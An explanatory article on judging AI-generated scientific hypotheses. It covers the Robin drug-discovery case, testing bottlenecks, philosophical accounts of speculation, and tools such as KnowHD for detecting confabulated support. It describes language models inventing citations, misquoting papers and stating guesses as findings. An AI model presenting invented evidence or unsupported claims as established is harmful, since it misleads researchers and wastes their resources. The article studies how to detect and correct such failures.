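# Telling productive speculation from confabulation in AI-generated scientific hypotheses

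## What do AI systems propose, and why is the answer slow to arrive?

An AI-generated scientific hypothesis is a claim that a computer program proposes as possibly true and worth testing. It can be a sentence about which drug might treat a disease, the structure of a molecule or crystal that nobody has made, or a mathematical conjecture (a statement that seems true but has not yet been proved). The goal of generating hypotheses by computer is several decades old. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a study of automated research systems, cites as an early case the "Robot Scientist", a machine that identified functional genes in yeast metabolism on its own.

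Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that AI now generates hypotheses far faster than older methods did, and that without reliable checks on a similar scale the excess could hold science back. Some of these hypotheses are speculation that leads to useful experiments, and others are confabulation, with invented support presented as real. Whether a hypothesis is true is a separate question. The result that settles it, called ground truth, may come from an experiment, a clinical trial or a proof, and in most of science it arrives long after the proposal.

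### Three kinds of proposer

The most familiar AI system that proposes hypotheses is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write fluent answers to questions. Because that text includes many scientific papers, the model can write a hypothesis the way a scientist would, with reasons and references. Many researchers ask for one in a chat window. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT. Scientists looking for a research direction often asked the model what to investigate, while those working on a specific question usually brought their own idea and asked the model to refine or judge it.

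More elaborate systems turn the language model into an agent, which Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) defines as a system built on a language model that has a goal and the tools to pursue it. An agent can plan steps, search databases, run code and correct some of its own errors. Several agents can also work as a team. Thakur's *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist, in which some agents generate ideas, others criticise, compare and refine them, and a supervising agent coordinates the work.

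A second kind of proposer is a generative model for chemistry or materials, which learns from known structures and outputs new ones instead of prose. It represents a molecule as a list of atoms and bonds, and a crystal as the small block of atoms that repeats through the solid. The user can often ask for a property, such as binding to a certain protein. Each output implies the hypothesis that the structure can exist and will behave as predicted.

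The third kind of system searches for mathematical patterns. Some of these programs compute a quantity for thousands of cases and look for a formula that fits them all. Others search for an object or a procedure that beats the best one known. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, takes a problem written as code and a way to score solutions. It generates many candidate programs, keeps the ones that score highest, and uses them to produce the next generation.

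These categories overlap, since agents can call on specialised models. ChemCrow, one of the systems that *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* reviews, joins a language model to chemistry software that helps plan how to make a molecule. It still helps to know what support came with a proposal. A pattern-searching program can show the cases it computed, and a generative model usually comes with a predicted score. A language model supplies an argument, which may be made up and still read as well as a sound one.

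### One proposal from start to finish

Most proposals that make progress pass through five stages: generation, screening, selection, test and follow-up. Robin, a team of AI agents from the San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse, is a convenient example because its developers described each stage. Robin started with only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025).

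To generate hypotheses, Robin first reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms of the disease that a laboratory could study. The top-ranked mechanism concerned the cells that support the retina and clear away its debris by swallowing it, a process called phagocytosis. Robin then went through about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might make those cells swallow more. BestHub's *Robin Integrates 550 Papers in 30 min, Closing the AI‑Driven Research Loop* reports a reading time of half an hour and a cost of about $10.76 per run, which works out to about 36 cents per candidate drug.

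The next stage, screening, involved no experiment. One agent wrote a report on each drug, and an AI judge, a language model that scores or ranks hypotheses, compared the reports in a tournament based on the scientific rationale, the drug's pharmacology and the quality of the supporting literature. At the selection stage, the human researchers chose the top five candidates to test in the lab. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads instead because they already had them.

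The researchers left the cells with each drug for one hour and with the beads for another three, then measured how much the cells had taken up. Y-27632, which blocks the ROCK family of enzymes, increased the uptake. Robin then recommended measuring gene activity in the treated cells and proposed more drugs, of which the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

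Robin's own analysis found a 7.5-fold increase in uptake over untreated cells, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both show an increase, but the estimates differ by more than a factor of four, so finishing the experiment did not settle how large the effect was. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues more generally that physical verification is slow and partial, and needs interpretation of its own.

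*Nature* published the Robin study in May 2026, a year after the preprint. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) includes a validation in cells taken from human retinas, added since the preprint. Nature Asia noted that the treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Half an hour of machine reading had led to a year of further work, and nobody yet knew whether the drug helps patients.

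### What a decisive test costs

How long it takes to test an AI system's proposal depends heavily on the field. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026), a preprint, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search. In the latter two, a computer can check a candidate with very little computation, often as soon as it appears, and systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Biomedical tests are slow, expensive, and only partly informative.

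A formal proof is the easiest kind of result to check, because mathematicians or AI systems write it in a language such as Lean, whose software verifies every step mechanically. But a conjecture without a proof can stay open indefinitely, however many cases agree with it. People also have to read and absorb the results. In Google DeepMind's essay, Thang Luong, who led a project there on AI-written proofs, warns of "proof indigestion", in which breakthroughs arrive faster than humans can review them.

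To test a predicted crystal, chemists have to make it. They commonly mix powders, heat them for hours or days, and then use X-rays to check whether the atoms have settled into the predicted arrangement. A failure is hard to interpret, since the crystal may be impossible or the recipe may have been wrong. The price varies with the ingredients and the number of recipes the laboratory tries. Robots help with some experiments. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports on automated laboratories working around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that the experiments that can be automated are still mostly some kinds of chemistry, and that anything involving animals is much harder.

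Tests on cells or proteins can be quick and, at scale, fairly cheap. The Robin assay needed four hours of incubation, plus time to grow the cells and prepare the samples. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for an automated laboratory meant to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years. If the plan holds and the grant covers everything, that is about $67 per protein and 200 proteins a day. But these tests address a narrow question. Thakur points out that results from cell lines cannot replace the later studies that establish whether a treatment is safe and effective in people.

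Those later studies take most of the time. MIT Technology Review's *Closing the data loop in AI-driven drug discovery* (2026) says that bringing a new drug to market takes 10 to 15 years and costs $1 billion to $2.5 billion, and that more than 90% of attempts fail. These figures cover all of development, not a single trial, but a drug has to go through most of that development before anyone can say that it works. ITIF's *AI drug discovery systems could strengthen biopharmaceutical innovation* (2026) cites a projection by BCG and the Wellcome Trust that AI could cut the time and cost of the early stages, discovery and preclinical work, by 25 to 50 percent. The projection does not cover trials in patients, whose length depends on how long the disease takes to respond.

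### Why the queue grows

When one step of a process speeds up and the next does not, work piles up between them. Sina illustrates this with an invented research group that has 10 good ideas a month and can test 8 of them. AI raises the ideas to 100 but the tests only to 10, leaving 90 ideas untested each month. The group would then gain far more from a better way of choosing among its ideas than from another hundred ideas.

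There is some evidence that this is happening. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT FutureTech group, combines usage records with a survey of scientists in the United States and Britain. Hall reports that about 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The respondents came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented, and the figures reflect their impressions rather than counts of hypotheses.

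The survey also did not examine the hypotheses in the backlog. Codreanu acknowledged this when Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, asked how good they were. Codreanu added that many seemed worth considering, but that is a guess. A longer queue could mean that AI is supplying more good ideas than laboratories can handle, or that it is supplying more ideas that only look plausible, and the survey does not show which.

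Checking also takes up researchers' time. The surveyed scientists who save time with AI save nearly seven hours a week on average, but 46% of them spend more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. About half of the respondents said that AI nudges them towards safer projects. This makes sense if tests are the scarce resource, because questions with ready data and a clear answer then become more attractive.

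Automation has also gone furthest where the answer comes back quickly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of "AI scientist" systems, found only nine that close the whole loop from hypothesis to result and back. Seven of them rely on a mechanical or executable check, which a computer can run by itself. Only one, a materials project called CAMEO that predates language models, had its loop externally validated by physical experiment.

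One response is to build more laboratories, and another is to make better use of existing testing capacity. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) locates the bottleneck in deciding which experiment would be informative, when a question is resolved, and when a system should make no claim because none of the explanations it is considering fits. A test whose result would be the same whether or not the hypothesis is true takes up capacity without providing evidence.

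### Reading a success story

A proposer is usually judged by its hit rate, the share of its tested hypotheses that pass a stated test. The choice of test matters as much as the percentage, because a hit could be a drug that doubles some activity in a dish or one that cures patients.

To judge a reported success, a reader needs to know how many hypotheses the system proposed, how many the researchers selected, how many they tested, how many passed, and how a comparison group did in the same test. The numbers selected and tested can differ because some molecules turn out to be impossible to make or buy, and leaving them out without saying so makes the hit rate look better. The comparison group might be hypotheses from human experts, from a simpler program, or picked at random. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a hit rate of 30% is superb or no better than luck.

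Leaving out failures can make random choices look skilled. Suppose that one in ten compounds in a chemical library passes an assay, and that ten laboratories each test five compounds picked at random. The chance that a given laboratory finds at least one hit is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so about four laboratories will have a hit to report, and the other six will probably publish nothing. Those four will have tested about 20 compounds and found all of the roughly five hits, so the published hit rate will be about 25% when the true rate is 10%. If they also report only their hits, the published record will contain only successes.

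Real reports often include some of the counts. Google DeepMind describes a study in which Gary Peltz of Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked in human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. This account includes a comparison group, which many lack, and reports the failures, but it covers only five drugs. If two of the five were going to work regardless of who chose them, there would be a 30% chance that both were among Co-Scientist's three.

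Unreported failures are a problem for the AI systems that propose hypotheses as well as for readers, because the published papers these systems learn from mostly report what worked. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the *Nature* papers on Robin and Co-Scientist both list better access to negative and unpublished results among the priorities for the next phase of development.

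## What separates speculation from confabulation?

Philosophers who defend speculation in science mostly agree that a hypothesis may be worth proposing even if it fails its test, but they disagree about what makes a hypothesis speculative. Some look at how much it risks or how little evidence it has, and others at what researchers can do with it. Computer scientists borrowed the word "confabulation" from the study of memory disorders to describe a particular kind of error in language models.

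### Boldness and missing evidence

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted scientists to propose bold hypotheses. As Currie (2021) explains in *Science & Speculation*, a hypothesis is bold in Popper's sense if it is highly falsifiable, meaning that many possible observations would conflict with it, and if it goes against what scientists currently accept. The claim that gravity weakens with the square of the distance for every heavenly body is more falsifiable than the same claim about the planets of our solar system, because an observation of any body could refute it. A theory with entirely new laws of motion departs further from accepted knowledge than one that exempts a few bodies from the old law.

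Neither part concerns where the hypothesis came from, so the definition applies equally to a person's guess and a program's. But a language model can generate hundreds of bold claims, and a laboratory can't choose which to test by boldness alone. Nor can it detect invented support that way, because adding a citation to a nonexistent paper leaves a hypothesis just as falsifiable and just as contrary to received wisdom.

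*Scientific Speculation* (2019), by the philosopher of science Peter Achinstein, defines speculating as introducing assumptions without knowing that there is evidence for them. The evidence may still exist, and the speculator may not even notice making the assumption. In the formal definition, a hypothesis is speculation for a particular person exactly when that person does not know that evidence for it exists, treats it as a candidate for truth, and introduces it to explain, unify, predict or calculate something.

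Achinstein adds a "truth-irrelevant" kind of speculation, in which nobody thinks the assumption might be true, such as the imaginary fluid that James Clerk Maxwell used to model electric and magnetic fields. Haufe, in a review of Achinstein's book *Speculation*, objects that Maxwell was no more speculating than Shakespeare was when he made Hamlet a nobleman. The dispute matters little for AI-generated hypotheses, because they are always proposed as possibly true.

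Deciding what counts as evidence is harder. Schindler, in another review of *Speculation*, describes two standards that Achinstein considers. Under the weaker one, a fact e is evidence for a hypothesis h if it raises the probability of h at all, that is, if p(h | e) > p(h). Under the stronger one, which Achinstein prefers, the probability that h and e have an explanatory connection, given e, must be greater than ½. Such a connection exists if one correctly explains the other or if something else explains both.

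Suppose one in a hundred candidate drugs works, and a good result in cells raises a candidate's chance of working to one in ten. On the weaker standard, that result is evidence, so a researcher who knows of it is no longer speculating. On the stronger standard, the researcher is still speculating, because an explanatory connection requires the hypothesis to be true, and the chance of that is only one in ten. More than 90% of attempts to develop a drug fail, so most drug candidates would probably remain speculation on this standard until late in their trials.

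Schindler finds the threshold of ½ arbitrary. He also thinks Achinstein is plainly wrong to be willing to call even Newton's law of gravitation a speculation. His third objection is that the definition confuses speculation with ignorance, since someone who has never learned of the evidence for man-made climate change is uninformed about the climate rather than speculating about it.

That last complaint is especially awkward for AI, because it is unclear who P would be. If a program knows nothing, then everything it outputs is speculation, even the boiling point of water. If it knows whatever was in its training text, then users usually can't find out whether it was speculating. Schindler's own view avoids this problem by defining speculation without reference to the speaker, as theorising with little or no evidence, though the boundary may be vague.

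The philosophers also differ over when speculation is acceptable. A moderate position, which Achinstein associates with Popper, allows it if the speculator goes on to test the idea. Achinstein objects that this leaves open when the test has to happen, which matters more when hypotheses arrive faster than laboratories can test them. He would judge a speculation by pragmatic standards that vary with the scientist's aims and situation, but Schindler complains that Achinstein never states those standards in his book.

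### What a speculation is for

Currie and Sterelny's *In defence of story-telling* calls speculation idle when it cannot or does not direct further inquiry. Productive speculation helps researchers construct rival scenarios and look for evidence that would favour one over another.

Most of their examples come from palaeontology and archaeology, where nobody can rerun the events. One team built a computer simulation of a sauropod, a long-necked dinosaur, from guesses about its anatomy and muscles. The simulation predicted how these animals walked, and fossil trackways supported the prediction. Before the simulation, nobody had a reason to treat the trackways as evidence on that point.

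Another hypothesis was that sauropods switched between two ways of regulating their body temperature as they grew. This would explain some puzzling things about them, but it had led to no further studies, so Currie and Sterelny class it as idle so far. This classification doesn't depend on plausibility. They find one archaeologist's interpretations of Palaeolithic figurines quite plausible but cannot see how anyone would test them.

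A new instrument or dataset can make an idle idea testable. A language model's account of what causes a disease may fit all the known facts and still be idle until somebody can name an observation that would count against it. *Getting from Here to There*, a paper on the value of speculation in the historical sciences, goes further and argues that inquiry cannot begin without some speculation when luck determines which evidence survives, as in the debate over who first settled the Americas.

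In this earlier work, Currie defined speculation as pursuing a hypothesis beyond what the evidence warrants, and used productivity to tell good speculation from bad. The 2021 paper instead defines speculation by its productivity, so a hypothesis is speculative when its function is to bring some benefit other than being well supported. It might open a new area of research, show that something is possible, or connect two bodies of knowledge. It might also act as scaffolding, a temporary platform from which researchers develop an experiment or a theory. Those benefits justify putting it forward. A well-supported hypothesis can therefore be speculative if researchers are using it in one of these ways.

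Currie raises several objections to evidence-based definitions. First, support never depends only on a hypothesis and its evidence. An inference from a bone to an extinct animal also relies on background knowledge of how fossils form and how people collected and stored the specimens, and a definition that considers only the bone and the conclusion omits this knowledge. Second, nearly every scientific result goes somewhat beyond its evidence. If that makes a result speculative, the word covers most of science and gives little guidance about any part of it. Currie also points out that scientists who label their own work speculative are usually telling readers how to use it. For example, one group proposed a model of how islands in the Philippines reached their current positions, and named the magnetic survey of the rocks that would show whether the model was feasible.

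Currie concedes that the objections to evidence-based definitions are not decisive, and gives two replies that a "determined defender" could make. The first is that any definition has to leave things out to isolate what matters. The second, more important reply is that the definition only has to identify which hypotheses are speculative, while a further inquiry, which can consider purposes and circumstances, establishes which of those are worth pursuing. Currie accepts this distinction but doubts that it helps much, because it leaves all the interesting work to the further inquiry.

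The defence looks stronger for AI-generated hypotheses than Currie allows. The purpose of a hypothesis comes from whoever uses it. When a program lists thirty drugs, one reader may take the list as a starting point for discussion and another as a recommendation, but the evidence for each drug is the same either way. And if a thoroughly confirmed hypothesis can count as speculative, readers can no longer judge from that label how far to trust a hypothesis. It seems better to define speculation as going beyond the evidence at hand, and to call it productive when it guides further inquiry.

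Much of Currie's argument still holds after this change. How good a speculation is does depend on its purpose, and a molecule that biologists want as a probe for an enzyme in a dish needs less support than one they want as a medicine. Currie also identifies a fair complaint, that someone has presented a speculation as though it should be judged on its evidence, or has mischaracterised that evidence. Similarly, Currie and Sterelny's list of the ways speculation becomes a vice includes being "disguised".

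### From memory disorder to language models

In medicine, confabulation means producing false memories without intending to deceive. The usual causes are brain damage and some dementias, and Korsakoff's syndrome is a well-known example. The patient's account is usually coherent and draws on real experiences, and the patient tends to stay confident in it despite contrary evidence. Questions sometimes prompt confabulation, including questions the patient should answer with "I don't know".

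Computer scientists first adopted a different word, hallucination. In image processing, it named a useful technique for adding plausible detail to a blurred picture of a face. Machine translation researchers later used it for faulty output that was unrelated to the source text. The meaning widened again with language models. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note that the word now covers a vast array of failures, and consider it unhelpful to group errors with such different causes.

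"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" defines confabulations as the subset of hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices among possible next words. In a companion post of the same title, OATML, the Oxford research group behind the paper, says a confabulating model makes something up for "no reason". For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the correct mutant protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D. The definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

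This definition suits questions that have known answers, and Farquhar and colleagues designed it for a method that detects unreliable answers by comparing the meanings of several replies. It suits hypotheses less well, because anyone can check whether a reply is arbitrary by asking again, but only someone who knows the right answer can tell whether it is incorrect. Pharmacologists know what sotorasib binds to, but it may take them ten years to learn whether a newly proposed drug helps patients.

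Dropping "incorrect" and keeping "arbitrary" would not solve the problem, because a researcher who asks for hypotheses often wants the replies to vary. Robin, the system that looked for treatments for macular degeneration, proposed thirty different drugs for the disease, and the variety was intentional. A model that cites the same non-existent paper every time falls outside the definition because it is consistent, although most readers would call the citation a confabulation. The definition also separates the two answers in the sotorasib example, counting only the wrong one as a confabulation even though the same unstable process produces both.

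For hypotheses, it is more useful to define confabulation by whether a claim has a basis. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* comes close to this when it describes confabulation as answering without enough knowledge, and treats arbitrary or inconsistent answers as the result. This is also nearer to the clinical meaning, in which a patient who has no memory of an event supplies a memory anyway. A system confabulates a hypothesis when it produces the claim, or the reasons for it, without a basis and presents them as if they had one. The basis could be a published result, a dataset, a calculation or an argument.

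People can check much of this before any experiment, including whether a paper exists and reports the result in question, and whether a program ran the calculation it describes. How a hypothesis is presented matters as well as its basis. If a researcher asks for ten wild guesses and the model provides ten labeled as such, none of them is confabulation, even if nothing supports them. They are speculation, and probably idle unless someone thinks of a way to test them.

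Checking the reasons a language model gives for a hypothesis shows whether they support it, which is what a laboratory choosing its next experiment needs to know. The check does not show how the model arrived at the hypothesis, because a model can give accurate and relevant reasons that had no influence on how it got there.

### Four test cases

To illustrate these definitions, suppose an AI system proposes that a drug already used for another illness would reduce liver scarring by blocking a certain enzyme.

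**The hypothesis is false but leads to a useful experiment.** The system presents the idea as a guess and describes the evidence for it accurately. Researchers give the drug to liver cells, confirm that it has blocked the enzyme, and find as much scarring as before. This shows that blocking the enzyme is not enough to reduce scarring in these cells, so they can lower the priority of every other proposal that relies on the same mechanism. If they hadn't measured the enzyme, they couldn't have ruled out that the drug never reached its target, and the failure would have taught them little.

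Speculation can be productive even when it is wrong. Currie takes the idea of scaffolding from Kirsten Walsh's study of how Isaac Newton used hypotheses. Researchers work out what they should observe if a hypothesis were true and design an experiment to look for it, and they learn something about the system whatever the result. In a famous example from 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, a medium that physicists believed carried light. They found none, and the ether does not exist, but the experiment was still very useful. Currie is more doubtful about hypotheses that scientists already know to be false, which in practice seldom serve as scaffolding.

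**The hypothesis is true, but the system invented the citation behind it.** The system states that an earlier study found less scarring in mice that received the drug, but there was no such study. The laboratory tests the drug anyway, and it works.

The support was a confabulation despite the success. Suppose that 5% of proposals of this kind are true, and that a real study with a positive result is four times as likely to exist if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A real study would then raise the odds from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. An invented study leaves the probability at 5%, provided the system is equally likely to invent citations for true and false hypotheses. A laboratory that trusts the invented citation would therefore spend money testing the hypothesis in the mistaken belief that it has a 17% chance of being true.

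Suppose an AI proposes a drug and cites mouse results that it invented, and one in twenty such drugs works anyway. When the drug works, the citation will seem reliable, and other researchers may use the invented results to choose a dose. Whether a hypothesis turns out to be true therefore doesn't determine whether it was confabulated, and a correct hypothesis doesn't excuse invented evidence.

**A known result is presented as new.** The system states that nobody has tried the drug against liver scarring, when a group tested it years ago and reported that it worked. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, a survey of AI agents in research, regard this as a basic problem for systems meant to produce new ideas. They ask how anyone can tell a real conceptual leap from a sophisticated rearrangement of the training data or a hallucination, and they report that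 language models often repeat themselves and lack originality.

Here the hypothesis is true and has more support than the system gave it. The doubtful claim is that the idea is new. If the system made that claim without searching the literature, it had no basis for it, and the claim is a confabulation. If it searched properly but missed a paper in an obscure journal, it made an ordinary mistake. Either way, the laboratory may pay for an experiment that somebody has already done. Repeating an experiment can be worthwhile, but the researchers should know that they are repeating it, and nobody should credit the system with a discovery.

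Under Achinstein's definition, the claim is a speculation for a chemist who has never come across the earlier paper, even though the evidence has been in print for years. This strange result again illustrates Schindler's objection about ignorance, and it is a good reason to compare a hypothesis with the published evidence, not with what one person knows.

**A sound guess is stated as a finding.** The system cites two real papers, one showing that a drug blocks an enzyme and the other showing that the enzyme is unusually active in scarred livers. It is reasonable to infer that the drug might reduce scarring, but the system writes that it *reduces* scarring, as if someone had observed this.

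Every citation checks out, so a check that only looks for invented papers would miss the problem. The claim that the drug has this effect still has no basis, because nobody has done the experiment. This is the disguised speculation that Currie and Sterelny warn about. Changing "reduces" to "might reduce" easily fixes it, making the sentence a productive speculation again with the same evidence behind it. Rewording can't fix an invented citation, because there is less evidence than the reader thought.

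The mistake is easy to make, because people who read a summary of research usually cannot tell when one of its sentences began as a guess. It can also do harm outside the laboratory. Currie mentions a physician's complaint that public concern about vaccines, some of it based on conjecture, has at times led to opposition to vaccination and a return of infections.

A single proposal can contain both confabulation and productive speculation. The invented mouse study might lead a laboratory to test a drug it would otherwise have ignored, which is why some researchers argue that hallucination can help discovery. Even if the drug worked, and the hypothesis was therefore worth testing, the study cited to support it would still be made up.

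### New combinations and deductions

In the fourth case, the system joined two real findings and drew a conclusion from them. Much AI-generated speculation takes this form, and it is often hard to tell whether the result is a creative idea or an invented connection. In *Deep Research*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI systems that search for information and write reports. They point out that original-looking output may contain fabricated links between sources. They think neither an AI judge's rating of an idea's originality nor a score for its distance from published work can separate creative recombination from unfounded claims.

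They suggest distinguishing generative novelty, which is a new combination or perspective, from deductive novelty, which is a conclusion that follows logically from known facts. The two need different kinds of support. A reader can check a deduction's premises and each of its steps. If the premises are true and the steps are valid, the conclusion is true, and no experiment is needed to establish it. A new combination has no such guarantee. A reader can ask only that the parts be real, that there be some reason to combine them, and that the system present the connection as its own suggestion rather than something its sources reported.

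A combination becomes misleading when it is written up as a deduction. "The drug blocks the enzyme, the enzyme drives scarring, so the drug will reduce scarring" is a valid deduction only with the added premises that enough of the drug reaches the liver, that no other enzyme takes over, and that what holds in a dish also holds in a patient. An experiment would have to test those premises. Unlike mathematicians, who can write down every premise and have a computer check the steps, biologists can rarely state them all, so most biological hypotheses that look like deductions are combinations with some premises left out.

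Shi and colleagues also propose that researchers link each claim to clear sources and register testable claims in advance, with a plan for verifying them. Readers can then check what each claim is based on, and the speculation is not idle because the plan commits someone to a test that could count against the hypothesis.

### Can a program confabulate?

A sceptic may object to the word "confabulation". A patient who confabulates believes the false memory, and doctors distinguish the condition from lying because the patient is sincere. If a language model has no beliefs, it cannot be sincere or insincere, and it has no past experiences to misremember. On this view the word is only a metaphor, and possibly a harmful one, because it encourages people to think of a program as a mind with a memory problem. Critics have said much the same about "hallucination". Some philosophers prefer to call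 the output bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without regard for its truth. A true statement from such a source would be true only by accident, like the hypothesis with the invented mouse study.

Farquhar and colleagues address the objection as it applies to the word "hallucination." They agree that people should be careful with metaphors about language models, but argue that the word caught on because it picks out an important phenomenon, which they try to make more precise. Their definition of confabulation doesn't require the model to have beliefs. It depends only on whether an answer is wrong and whether it changes when someone repeats the same question, and an observer can check both.

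The same reply works for a definition that starts from the basis of a claim. We can check the scientific literature for the mouse study and the system's records for a search. We can also use the text and the conventions of scientific writing to decide whether "presents as if it had one" applies, even though that phrase seems to require a mind. Whether a person or a program wrote the sentence, readers take a citation to mean that the paper exists and supports the sentence it follows, and a plain statement of a result to mean that somebody obtained it.

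The objection still limits what the word can explain. Calling a reference confabulated describes what is wrong with it, but not why the model produced it, and the cause may have nothing in common with the cause of confabulation in a patient with brain damage. An engineer who wants a language model to invent fewer papers therefore can't rely on what doctors know about Korsakoff's syndrome.

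## Can checking sources and repeating the question expose an invented hypothesis?

Software can look for confabulated claims by searching the published literature for the basis of each claim behind a hypothesis. It can also ask the model the same question several times, because a model that is making up an answer may give a different one each time. Both checks take few resources compared with an experiment. They work much better on the reasons for a hypothesis than on the hypothesis itself.

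### Looking up each claim

*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes KnowHD, a program that measures groundedness, the share of the factual claims behind a hypothesis that known sources fully support. A language model first splits the hypothesis and its reasoning into single claims, since one argument often mixes well-known facts with unsupported claims. For each claim, KnowHD retrieves documents from PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers, or links from a knowledge graph, which records relations such as "this chemical inhibits this gene". A language model then judges whether this evidence fully supports the claim.

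Suppose KnowHD checks the earlier example of an existing drug proposed for liver scarring, and finds five claims in the argument:

1. The drug blocks a certain enzyme.
2. That enzyme is unusually active in scarred livers.
3. The drug reaches the liver at ordinary doses.
4. In an earlier study, mice that received the drug developed less scarring.
5. The drug will reduce scarring in patients.

Published papers support the first three claims. The mouse study does not exist, and nobody has given the drug to patients with scarred livers, so the score is 3/5, or 60%. The individual verdicts are more useful than the total because claims 4 and 5 each lower the score by 20 points, although claim 4 is invented and claim 5 is the hypothesis the laboratory wants to test.

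According to the appendix of *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, KnowHD retrieves eight documents per claim and ranks them by matching words, so it can miss a paper that states the same fact in different words. The judging model answers only 1 or 0, so a claim the papers contradict gets the same score as one they never mention. KnowHD also accepts support from any paper it finds, so a true statement with a made-up reference can pass, and somebody still has to look up the reference.

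The score also depends on which sources the checker can search. GPT-4o-mini proposed relations between chemicals and genes from memory, and KnowHD checked the same arguments against different sources. It could support 45% of the claims using the knowledge graph, 67% using papers and 74% using both. An unsupported claim may therefore be invented, or it may be a fact missing from the sources searched.

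Asking the model for its own evidence is a poor substitute for a search. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 17 medical hypotheses about cause and effect. The models judged between 9 and 14 of them correctly. But when they quoted papers in support, only 41% of GPT-4o's quotations were accurate, and at most 4% of any other model's. A correct verdict therefore doesn't show that the evidence offered for it is real.

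### Does support predict truth?

Groundedness helps in choosing experiments only if well-supported hypotheses are more likely to be true. To test this, Xiong and colleagues built TruthHypo, a set of 2,024 questions about biomedical relations. For each question, a model has to predict whether the relation between a pair, such as a chemical and a gene, is positive, negative or absent. The researchers took the relations from papers published from 2024 onwards and kept only those reported in more than one paper. The models had been trained on earlier material, and any papers or database links they received dated from before 2023.

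GPT-4o did best, answering 66.95% correctly when given both papers and database links. That is well above the 41% it would get by always choosing the most common answer for each type of pair, but it was still wrong about a third of the time. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 43% without the extra material and just under 40% with it. The "absent" answers are less certain than the others, because they mean only that the database lists no relation for the pair, and researchers may yet find one.

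Groundedness helped identify correct answers. On chemical and gene questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 60.96% of the time overall and 72.77% of the time when groundedness exceeded 80%. That is a useful gain for a check that requires no experiment, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses above the threshold were still wrong. The threshold was also not very strict, since the average groundedness in this setting was about 79%.

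The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write five candidate hypotheses for each question and kept the one with the highest groundedness. With papers and database links available, this raised accuracy from 59.93% to 63.44%, about 71 more correct answers out of 2,024. Majority voting, which takes the most common of the five answers, reached 60.52%. When the model had only its memory, voting was more accurate than groundedness, at 61.86% against 59.83%, and simpler because it didn't require checking the reasoning.

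A small study with open-ended hypotheses is less convincing. Two experts compared 54 pairs of hypotheses, each with one well-grounded and one poorly grounded, and judged the well-grounded one more likely to be true 59.26% of the time. The paper reports a p-value of 0.027, but 59.26% of 54 is 32, and a fair coin would land heads at least 32 times in 54 tosses about 11% of the time. The experts were also giving opinions, which no experiment tested.

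### Tests with newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and current models are far stronger, so the accuracy figures from TruthHypo are now mainly of historical interest. The nearest successor is the benchmark in *HypoKG* (Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar, 2026), which has 13,200 hypotheses from six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. Each hypothesis was supposed to connect an enzyme to a rare disease, and for 94.5% of the 550 pairs, a PubMed search found no paper that mentioned both. Sometimes the model was given only the names of the enzyme and the disease, and sometimes it was also given the chain of database links between them.

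AI judges scored the results out of 25. Hypotheses written from the two names alone scored highest, averaging 16.68, against 15.14 for the better of the two versions that used the chain. They did worse on one criterion, "evidence proportionality", which measures whether the strength of a claim matches the evidence the model had, averaging 2.58 out of 5 against 2.81. That gap is small, and the judges had access to what information each model had received. Three human experts without that access found a much larger gap, 2.11 against 3.48. All three flagged speculative leaps in the hypothesis written from names alone for 50 of the 55 pairs they examined.

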